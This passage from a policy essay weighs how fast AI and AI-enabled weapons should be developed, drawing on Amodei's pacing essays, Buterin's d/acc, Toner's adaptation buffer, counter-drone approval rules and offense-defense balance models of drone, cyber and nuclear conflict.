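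On 30 November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, admit outside evaluators, pace frontier development in general and observe a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the model's trained parameters. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better ones.

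Of the work a delay allows, securing the model's weights guards most directly against copying. Anyone who steals the weights has the model without paying to train it, so a company that trains a model before it can protect the weights may also be paying for a rival's model. In that case, a few weeks of security work could matter more than the same time spent on testing.

Amodei's worries about alignment, like Scharre's, concern AI that fails its own makers. His answer to competition from China is to slow China down as well. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei backs three bills to tighten chip controls and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees but finds Anthropic's precautions inadequate. He objects that the company is still racing to build superintelligence and that this induces others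 to race.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, another critic, Dave Karpf (2026), welcomes the idea that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked for a slower one. If everybody slows down equally, the company in front stays there. Amodei does ask for laws that would bind Anthropic too, which goes beyond self-policing, but the steps the company has taken so far are voluntary.

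### What Amodei thinks of the weapons

He wants democracies to keep AI-enabled weapons. In the January essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, he says they should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He entirely rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He finds fully autonomous weapons a harder case because they have "legitimate uses in defending democracy, while also being prone to abuse".

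Amodei is mostly concerned about abuse by governments. An ordinary army needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, whereas an army of autonomous drones could need only a handful. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports his concern that there would be too few "fingers on the button", and Business Today (2026) reports a warning from March that a single leader might control ten million drones. This danger would exist even if no rogue state ever copied anything. Amodei supports slower development of frontier models and limits on how governments use autonomous weapons, but it would be a mistake to cite him as supporting slow weapons development in general.

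### Pacing, a pause and a ban

Pacing means limiting the speed of development so that testing, safeguards and defences can keep up. Amodei wants this for frontier models and says it "does not mean halting". Regan and Davidovic want something similar for the deployment of weapons.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Amodei thinks this made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He likens it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his November essay he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But a week later Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that he would support a verifiable global pause that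 included China. These statements are compatible if he was rejecting only the kinds of pause he thinks are available.

A ban forbids a kind of weapon indefinitely and leaves other work alone. The signatories of the 2015 open letter wanted to ban offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". A week later, the philosopher Peter Asaro argued for an international agreement in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The signatories explicitly excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones from the ban, and they did not ask anyone to slow down AI research. A person can therefore support both a ban on autonomous weapons and rapid progress in AI. Hassabis, who signed the letter, runs one of the leading AI companies.

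The copying argument supports pacing more strongly than a pause or a ban, because it depends on defences catching up. A pause would help them catch up only if someone worked on defences while it lasted. A ban could keep armies from mass-producing the weapons that the 2015 signatories expected to reach the black market, but a government that ignored the ban could still supply them.

### If a rogue state invents the weapon anyway

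This restraint may be wasted if a rogue state can invent the weapon without help. Iran developed the Shahed attack drone, and Russia's Gerans are versions of it, so a major military power copied the supposed follower. American restraint would not have prevented Iran from developing the drone.

The 2015 letter makes this objection harder to answer. If autonomous weapons need no rare materials, they are easy to copy but also easier to invent independently, so a leading state that holds back would delay its enemies very little.

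Supporters of a slow pace can reply that copying saves time even for a state that could develop the weapon alone. The Shahed runs on a copy of a German engine. If a state needs ten years to develop a weapon on its own and four with a captured example to study, the defenders lose six years of preparation.

The strength of this reply depends on the weapon. It is weak for a drone that recognizes a tank in the last seconds of its flight, because civilian researchers have published most of what its makers need to know. It is also weak for a stealth bomber, which is very expensive to build even with the plans. It is much stronger for a frontier model that can find unknown flaws in software. Few organizations can afford to train one, but anyone who obtains the weights and enough computers can run it.

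Holding back also does not help against a state that is already close to having the weapon. The leading state then needs a defence, and engineers can hardly design one without studying how the attack would work. Even a government that decided not to deploy the weapon would have reason to continue some of the research.

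## The case for building defences first

A delay protects a country only if a defence is ready when the delay ends. Some people would therefore choose a different speed for each technology, rather than develop everything fast or everything slowly. They would speed up technologies that mainly protect people, slow down those that mainly help an attacker, and use any head start to prepare defences. They apply this approach to both weapons and frontier models.

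### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Academics call this differential technology development. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) start from the example of climate policy. Governments that want less warming have pushed low-emission energy technologies ahead of the rest, rather than trying to slow them all. The paper proposes a similar approach to AI and synthetic biology.

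The order in which weapons and defences are developed matters. Suppose an attack drone needs three more years of work and the interceptor that can stop it needs five. A government that moves engineers from the drone to the interceptor may be able to finish the interceptor first without doing less research overall.

Sandbrink and colleagues favour developing defences, safety measures, and lower-risk substitutes sooner. An interceptor is a defence, and software that reliably keeps an armed drone inside a set area is a safety measure. A small program that can only recognize drones could be a substitute for a general-purpose model that could also help plan a cyberattack.

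Building defences first only works if people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach may still be useful after a harmful technology has spread widely. This is relevant to small attack drones, which many armies and armed groups already have. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), mentions halting risky technologies as well as delaying them. A defence ministry can influence the timing of weapons research because it funds much of it, but it has less influence over commercial AI companies.

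### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a political aim in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls his version d/acc, for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. He thinks that free societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, and that people who are easy to attack may turn to a strong protector who then stays in power permanently.

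Buterin has mixed feelings about enthusiasm for military technology, because it seems to require believing that the dominant power will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future. He counts missile defence as a defensive technology, but he thinks resilient infrastructure is the most underrated one. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than from blast and radiation. Equipment that helps people live without long supply chains would save many lives, and an attacker would have little use for it.

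Buterin argues in his follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), that simply slowing technology down is unstable, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. He grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far. But the objection he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who say that if superintelligent AI is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all these defences, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work.

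Buterin's first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. A power company would then have a strong reason to secure its computers. If liability isn't enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week, and the approval would cover either all the chips or none. He wants this all-or-none rule partly because safety laws usually exempt armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He supports slowing the development of frontier models in an emergency, to allow more time to build defences.

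### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains where defenders might get that time without an emergency. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is writing about hackers and terrorists who misuse AI models, rather than about drones or missiles. Her argument goes like this:

1. A few well-funded developers build the first model with some dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid.
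2. The newest models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of reproducing that particular ability falls quickly.
3. More and more people can afford it, until it runs on a good gaming computer.
4. In the meantime, defenders know roughly what is coming and can prepare.

Toner calls this interval the adaptation buffer. She thinks governments should focus on using it well, because they can't keep a given ability out of reach forever. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only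 because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

Many of the preparations Toner suggests don't involve AI. They include helping power and water companies rework their security, planning for recovery after a large cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she isn't an expert on computer security or biosecurity and means these only as a sketch. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) focuses more on AI. It recommends models that learn what normal activity looks like in a computer system, then flag and contain anything unusual.

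Toner accepts some limits on access, and likes the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before equivalents are openly available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions on what models can do. Toner also wants better forecasts, for instance from trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. With a clear forecast, defenders can start work before the dangerous model exists.

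She admits all this could fail. Several threats might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer.

### When slowing the leader gives defenders more time

Slower frontier development would lengthen the buffer only if the followers' progress depends on the leader's. Suppose tests in year 1 show that the next generation of models will be able to find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations. The leading company would have such a model in year 2, and a hostile state would have one in year 4.

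| | Leader has the model | Hostile state has one | Time to prepare after the warning | Time defenders can use the leader's model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Year 2 | Year 4 | 3 years | 2 years |
| Leader trains it a year later; the hostile state copies | Year 3 | Year 5 | 4 years | 2 years |
| Leader trains it a year later; the hostile state works independently | Year 3 | Year 4 | 3 years | 1 year |
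| Leader trains it on time but prevents copying for an extra year | Year 2 | Year 5 | 4 years | 3 years |

If the hostile state copies the leader's model, slower training gives defenders an extra year, provided they act on the warning. If they wait until the leader's model appears, they have two years either way. If the hostile state works independently, the delay gives defenders no extra time, and they lose a year in which they could have used the leader's model to find and repair flaws.

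Most followers probably fall between these cases. For example, a Chinese laboratory that relies partly on distillation would slow down if the American frontier did, but by less.

The last row is best for defenders. The company trains the model on schedule, lets people who protect power stations use it, and keeps everyone else from copying it. This requires very good security, because defenders would have no lead if someone stole the weights in year 2.

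### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Supporters of fast development and supporters of caution come closest to agreeing on counter-drone defence. Unauthorized drones have recently flown over American military bases and other sensitive sites, including Fort McNair in Washington. Slow approvals have long delayed the jammers, lasers and other weapons that might stop them.

In December 2025 the Pentagon merged about ten old memoranda on the subject and told commanders that they had discretion to defend their airspace, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* ("C-UAS" means counter-drone systems). Hegseth followed this with a memorandum on faster approvals, which he signed on 28 September 2026 and reissued with corrections on 5 November. It concerns fielding, and it sets out to remove four causes of delay, which *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals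 to Defend US Airspace* (2026) describes in detail:

- A single process for software security approvals should take days or weeks instead of months, for systems that have passed testing.
- The department's chief information officer must recommend ways to approve radio frequencies faster.
- The army, navy and other services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
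- Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and share the results.

Officials must also treat delay as an operational risk. As Vincent reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026), they have to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If they don't act on a request within 30 days, the applicant notifies Hegseth's office. The November corrections left most of the policy unchanged and mainly changed which lawyers handle the reviews.

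This policy shares Hegseth's reasoning from January that waiting has risks too, but people who want a slower pace for most weapons can also accept it. A jammer that guards an American base does little to threaten another country, so it gives rivals little reason to arm. Much of the time saved comes from doing each review once and sharing the results, and the memorandum doesn't change the rules for using these weapons. Testing is also closer to a condition of approval than it is in NSPM-11, because officials can use interim approvals when tests support a finding of low or manageable risk.

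Cautious people might still worry about two of its provisions. Officials must explain refusals in writing, which gives them a reason to approve doubtful requests. A machine-learning system may also behave differently after a software update that nobody considered a material change.

Haste could also endanger aircraft, since equipment that jams drones can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners. On 9 November five federal departments announced an agreement meant to prevent this. Vincent reports in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will quickly assess the safety of proposed systems, recommend ways to reduce the risk and close airspace if necessary. The departments didn't publish the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether the FAA could stop the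 military from using a system it considered unsafe.

### The dual-use objection

The main objection to building defences first is that defence and attack often use the same technology, so work on one advances the other. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to take this objection seriously. AI's growing scientific abilities have increased concern about biological weapons, but they can also help researchers design vaccines. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Similarly, a model that finds software flaws for an engineer to repair can also find them for an intruder to exploit.

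The overlap between offence and defence extends to military organization. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Under that arrangement, good guidance software for an interceptor could spread more easily to the teams that build attack drones. Better defences can also make a government more willing to attack, because it has less to fear from retaliation.

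The best reply to the objection that defences can be turned into weapons is that some are much harder to convert than others. Buterin concedes that people will disagree about how to classify some technologies, but he doesn't think this defeats the principle. He looks for tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying.

Patched software is close to ideal by this standard, because nobody can attack a power station with a repaired version of its control program. But attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then target anyone who hasn't installed the update. The model that found the flaw is also useful to attackers, which is a reason to give it to defenders first.

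Hardened sites are similarly hard to misuse. A rogue state can protect its own equipment with concrete roofs over transformers, buried cables and stores of spare parts, but these give it no new way to hurt anyone.

Interceptors are the hardest case because they are the defences most like the weapons they are meant to stop. A laser fixed to a base can't fly to a distant city, but an interceptor drone with retrained software and perhaps a different warhead might hit a truck, although a short range would limit the damage. A government that hurries interceptors into service therefore has reason to restrict exports and protect the guidance software, precautions that would make little sense for concrete shelters. Building only shelters wouldn't avoid the problem, because soldiers on the move can't take them along and need interceptors or something like them.

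## Do AI weapons favour the attacker?

Both sides of the argument about pace can use the claim that AI favours attackers. People who want to move fast can argue that a country can't rely on its defences and so needs to be able to strike back, while people who want to go slowly can argue that a new weapon will badly hurt its inventor once somebody copies it. If AI favours defenders, there is less reason for either fear, because a late start or a leak would do less harm.

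The answer probably differs between drones, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and so does the meaning of "slow down". For drones, the dispute over slowing down is mostly about fielding weapons, while for cyberattacks and biological weapons it is mostly about frontier models.

### What an advantage for attack means

Robert Jervis split the question in two. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, is better off striking first or waiting.

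Arms races tend to die down if fifty cents of defence offsets a dollar of attack, because each side's reaction is smaller than the build-up that prompted it. But if striking first gives an advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that neither government wanted. AI could help calm arms races while making such wars more likely, because cheap interceptor drones make defence more affordable, but software that lists a thousand targets in a day gives an advantage to whoever shoots first.

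Governments have misjudged the balance between attack and defence before. Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century persuaded most European leaders that the next war would also be short, with few casualties. But by 1914 machine guns and barbed wire meant that attackers would suffer extremely heavy losses, which the armies learned only after they had launched their offensives.

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, propose dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This is roughly the inverse of the cost-exchange ratio, so here a higher number favours the defender. Their measure suits invasions. Attackers who raid a power station with drones aren't trying to take territory, so an analyst has to choose another measure of success, such as the number of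 hits.

How bad an advantage for attack would be is also debatable. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large forces and still fight large wars. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but short and relatively cheap. Even a short, cheap war could be disastrous, though, if it were fought with engineered diseases.

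### Why the amount of spending matters

The balance can change even if the weapons stay the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides buy more. Their example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of cost. The German army exploited the gap in 1940. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France could have closed it, and the extra money would probably have helped France more.

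Garfinkel and Dafoe turn this idea into a model. An attacker can try to break through a border at any of ten points. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each point, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it against a tenth of a unit, loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. If each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at every point and no attackers get through.

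Searching for software flaws works in much the same way. The attacker wants flaws that the defender hasn't found and repaired. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each unit of effort finds one at random. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can usually exploit what it finds. But if both search enough to find all ten, the defender repairs them all and the attacker has nothing left to exploit.

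| Investment by each side | Troops that break through | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, as each side adds resources, the attacker gains at first and then loses ground. Attackers can exploit gaps in a thin defence, but those gaps close as the defence thickens. This matters for AI because software is easy to scale up. Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as giving both sides a much larger staff.

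Missiles don't follow this pattern. To make a ship completely safe, the defender would have to fire interceptors so densely that they would get in each other's way. Every attacking missile therefore has some chance of getting through, and if both sides double their missiles, twice as many hit.

Drone swarms might behave more like troops on a border. Defending drones can hover around a target, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might close every gap in a defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "plausible but far from certain". They also expect growing swarms to help attackers first, so there could be some dangerous years even if defenders eventually benefit.

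### A raid by a hundred drones

The arithmetic of a raid is simple:

expected hits = drones sent × chance of escaping interception × chance of hitting the target

Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones at $35,000 each, $3.5 million in total. The defender has 80 missiles at $4 million each, and each missile has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. Both prices are assumptions, close to common public estimates for a Shahed drone and a Patriot missile. The missiles destroy 72 drones and 28 get through, 20 of them because the defender has run out of missiles. The defence costs $320 million, about 91 times as much as the attack.

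Now suppose the defender sends two interceptor drones against each attacking drone, and each interceptor succeeds 60 percent of the time. An attacking drone has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance of escaping both, so 16 of the 100 get through. At an assumed $3,000 each, the 200 interceptors cost $600,000. *Iran war's new defence lesson* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that the United States and India are racing to build interceptors for $5,000 each, which would raise the total to $1 million. At either price, the defender spends much less than the attacker and stops more drones.

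Onboard guidance raises the last number in the formula. If the drones that get through hit their targets 20 percent of the time without it and 70 percent with it, the raid goes like this:

| Defence | Cost | Drones that get through | Hits without guidance | Hits with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 missiles | $320 million | 28 | 5.6 | 19.6 |
| 200 interceptor drones | $1 million | 16 | 3.2 | 11.2 |
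| 400 interceptor drones | $2 million | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Guidance more than triples the damage the drones do. But a defender who doubles the number of interceptors suffers fewer hits than it did from unguided drones, and still spends less than the attacker. A defender who relies on expensive missiles can't afford to do this.

Saturation is clearest when the attacker sends 200 drones against the same defences. The 80 missiles still destroy 72, so 128 get through, including 120 that had no missile fired at them. With 200 interceptors, there is only one for each drone, and 80 get through.

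The formula overstates the case for interceptors in some ways. It treats each attempt as independent, but fog or a failed radar can make them all miss. The prices exclude the radars and crews that find the drones. Guidance can also help a drone escape interception if the defence relies partly on jamming.

The cost-exchange ratio is also incomplete, because it leaves out how many hits the missiles prevent. The $320 million of missiles prevents about 14 hits by unguided drones, at $22 million each, or about 50 by guided drones, at a little over $6 million each. The missiles are better value against guided drones because each drone they destroy would have been more likely to hit something.

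### Interception rates and empty launchers

Defenders have done well against slow drones. On the night of 7 September 2025, Russia sent just over 800 drones and decoys and 13 missiles at Ukraine. Ukraine's air force reported shooting down or jamming 747 of the drones (roughly 92 percent) and 4 of the missiles (roughly 31 percent). During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel's defence ministry reported success rates of about 86 percent against Iranian ballistic missiles and 99 percent against drones.

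Both counts come from the defenders, who had reasons to make their defences look good. Ukraine's total includes decoys, which do little damage if they get through. Still, flattering statistics probably don't explain why drones were so much easier to stop than missiles. Ballistic missiles are hard to stop because of their speed, which has little to do with AI.

A high interception rate is also less comforting when the raids are this large. Ukraine stopped 92 percent of the drones in one night, but around sixty got through, and Russia could try again the next night.

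In 2026 the most visible problem has been a shortage of interceptors. Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reports that in early August Ukraine was urgently seeking Patriot missiles to stop nightly ballistic missile strikes. The war with Iran had drained arsenals in the United States and the Gulf, and some European countries were keeping missiles they might need themselves.

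The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the latest fighting with Iran had further reduced American stocks of interceptors for Patriot and for THAAD, a system that stops ballistic missiles at greater heights (Arab News, *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles*, 2026). To save what was left, the United States and its allies might have to take more risks, such as firing one interceptor at a target instead of the preferred two, or not firing at some targets.

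*Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) describes Iranian strikes that mix attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles. Each interceptor the defender fires at a drone leaves one fewer for the ballistic missiles that follow. This tactic, called saturation, doesn't require machine learning. An attacker can saturate defences with plenty of cheap drones and some good missiles.

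So the shortages are good evidence that cheap mass attacks strain expensive defences, but weak evidence about AI. They also don't show that the interceptors miss, because a defence can have an excellent interception rate until it runs out of interceptors.

### Hit rates with AI guidance

AI makes a clearer difference near the front line, where jamming is a main defence against small drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a unit would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

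If that is roughly right, a modest piece of software gives the attacker about five times as many hits per drone. Nobody has run a controlled comparison, though, and crews may save their guided drones for targets that suit them, such as a vehicle standing in the open. The advantage will also shrink if the other side learns to fool the cameras.

More successful drone strikes do not necessarily favour the aggressor, because they can also make an invasion harder. Ukraine is using these drones to stop Russian troops from advancing into its territory.

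### Other ways to stop a drone

Defenders have several alternatives to missiles, and each works against a different part of the problem.

Guns are the oldest defence against drones. Ukraine uses machine guns on trucks and radar-guided anti-aircraft guns such as the German Gepard. Ammunition is cheap, but a gun protects only a few kilometres around it, so a large country needs many of them. Russia has also flown its long-range drones higher, out of reach of the machine guns.

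Interceptor drones can reach higher and cover more ground. But they have to catch their target, so the faster jet-powered Gerans are a big problem.

A laser burns through a drone or blinds its camera. Each shot costs little more than the electricity, and the laser can keep firing as long as it has power. But the beam has to stay on one spot for a few seconds, the laser can deal with only one drone at a time, and clouds or smoke weaken the beam. Israel announced in May 2025 that its lasers had shot down dozens of drones launched by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Ukraine's success against a jet-powered Geran suggests that speed alone doesn't protect a drone from a laser.

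High-power microwaves are the most direct defence against drone swarms, because one burst can disable the electronics of every drone in its path. In August 2025 the American company Epirus disabled 49 drones at once, but it ran the demonstration itself, and the drones may have had no shielding. Microwave weapons also have a short range, so they suit a base or an airport better than a whole city.

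Onboard guidance helps a drone more against jamming than against defences such as guns and lasers. A drone that finds its own way to a power station still has to fly past the guns protecting it. Coordination between drones helps more against guns and lasers, because a well-timed swarm can arrive from all sides at once.

Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, thinks cheap drones have already transformed war through what he calls a "mass effect". He explains it partly with salvo equations, which are related to the formula above. He also cites the Red Queen effect, in which both sides have to keep adapting to stay level, and Jevons's paradox, in which people use more of something in total as it becomes cheaper to use. On this view, a cheaper interceptor won't end the contest, because attackers will build even more drones.

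### The sceptics on drones

The best-known sceptics, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), think that analysts have assumed an advantage for attack without checking. The title of their paper, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, refers to the British politician Stanley Baldwin's 1932 claim that "the bomber will always get through", which radar later proved wrong. They reviewed the technical literature on radar, signal processing and air defence to find out whether drones are different.

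They examine three features that supposedly let drones slip past:

- Small size makes a drone harder for radar to see, but it shortens the range of detection only a little.
- Slow speed helps because radars normally filter out slow objects such as birds. Operators can change the filter.
- Low altitude hides a drone behind the curve of the earth and the terrain. A radar on a mast, a mountain or an aircraft sees much further.

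They conclude that the drones of the time had no systematic advantage against a country with modern, integrated air defences, meaning radars and weapons of several kinds that share information. They are more cautious about the future, but object to forecasts that assume better drones and unchanged defences, since better sensors and machine learning also help to find drones.

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues studied three wars that had supposedly proved the power of drones: the fighting in western Libya in 2019 and 2020, the Syrian civil war, and Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. They describe air war as a contest between hiders and finders, in which anyone exposed to modern weapons suffers heavy losses. They argue that drones haven't changed this, because they are vulnerable to jamming and air defences and need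 skilled crews and expensive support. A great power could therefore rebalance a drone war by sending its ally air defences and people who know how to use them.

This work is limited to drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, such as the American Reaper. That excludes the Shahed, which weighs around 200 kilograms, and the drones used to hunt soldiers in Ukraine, which weigh a few kilograms. Calcara and colleagues left out the smallest drones because, they argued, short range and light payload limit them to the tactical level at most. That looked reasonable in 2022, but in June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia on trucks and used them to destroy strategic bombers on their airfields, which suggests that small drones can have more than tactical effects.

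So their results don't settle the dispute over the cheap drones that worry people most. But their method of comparing next year's drones with next year's defences is still the right one.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, reaches a similar conclusion about land war for different reasons. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he guesses that AI will favour the defence in conventional operations. Better sensors and targeting make it more dangerous to be seen, and an army that wants territory has to leave cover and cross open ground. He adds that defenders might lay much more sophisticated, controllable mines.

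That applies to taking territory. It is little help to a city under bombardment, because an attacker using Shahed drones doesn't need to hold the ground they hit. Drones could make invasions harder and raids easier, and a country worried about a distant rogue state has more reason to fear raids than invasions.

### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

The most extreme fear is that the first country with very advanced AI could disarm its nuclear rivals. Fearon thinks this is unlikely, even if the AI is far more capable than people.

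Nuclear weapons changed war, he argues, because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that protection, AI would have to let a country destroy all of an opponent's weapons in one strike or stop every weapon the opponent launches.

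The first task requires finding and hitting submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of machines and people have to perform correctly in an operation that nobody can rehearse. If the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, it has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Even if AI raises each chance to 99.9 percent, there is still about a one in ten chance that at least one weapon survives.

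The opponent also has time to make the task harder. It can add decoys, move its launchers at random, and isolate its weapons-control computers from outside networks. It could even operate missile submarines in large lakes, where the enemy's submarine hunters can't follow.

Perfect missile defence faces similar problems. An opponent can overwhelm it with decoys and manoeuvring missiles, or avoid it altogether. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because of concerns about American missile defences. A desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance. Fearon points out that traffickers get huge quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them.

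If he is right, being second to develop a powerful AI system wouldn't leave a nuclear-armed country defenceless, which removes one of the strongest reasons to rush frontier models. Countries without nuclear weapons, such as Ukraine or the Gulf states, can take little reassurance from his argument. Nuclear weapons also don't prevent smaller attacks, such as the drone attack that reached Russia's bombers.

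Some of these countermeasures are themselves frightening, and Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence would bring new dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

### Cyberattack

AI has already helped attackers in cyberspace. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence from AI companies that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in real operations. It is much less clear whether the advantage will last.

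The model of software flaws gives some reason for hope. If defenders ever find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones, attackers will run short of flaws to exploit. AI tools may also tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders because they can repair any flaw that both sides find. The dangerous period is when the tools can find many flaws but not nearly all of them.

The model also shows how much defenders gain by using the better tools first. In the program with ten flaws, if both sides have found five, the attacker can expect to hold 2.5 that the defender has missed. If the defender has found eight and the attacker three, the expected number falls to 0.6.

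Defenders can't always fix a flaw as soon as they find it. A power company may have to wait months to install an update because it can't switch off the equipment, or because the new version might break something else. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) sees a lasting asymmetry between attackers, who can adapt immediately to a new defence, and defenders, who have to change working systems safely.

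Bono models the contest as follows. AI helps attackers in two ways: it makes their attacks stronger, and it helps them get around whatever the defender has installed. In a simplified form, the chance of a break-in is

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + e)]

where q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack, and e is the effective strength of the defender's AI. Start with a 20 percent chance of a break-in. If only the defender adopts AI, with e = 3, the chance falls to about 6 percent. If the attacker's AI then doubles the strength of the attack, it rises to 11 percent. If that AI also halves the effectiveness of the defence, it reaches 17 percent, and the defender has lost most of what it gained.

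The numbers are only illustrative. The second effect means that a defender's spending can encourage the attacker to spend as well, because the more the defender installs, the more the attacker gains by learning to evade it.

Bono thinks sharing information matters more than spending. A large organisation has many ways in, including email, laptops and cloud accounts. If it protects each one separately, each addition spreads its effort thinner. If a warning from one improves detection just as much at all the others, having many ways in no longer helps the attacker. The same should hold between organisations, but a company that shares its warnings mostly helps others, so companies probably share too little. Shared warnings also can't prevent attackers from compromising a supplier whose software thousands of companies trust, though they can help those companies catch the intruders afterwards.

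No measurements support this theory yet, but it suggests that a country could improve its position without building cyberweapons faster.

### Biological weapons

An advantage for attackers seems most plausible in biology, where it would also do the most harm. Fearon worries more about biological threats than about any new battlefield weapon. He is more concerned about individuals, armed groups and laboratory accidents than about governments. He writes that if AI let anyone design, build and release a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

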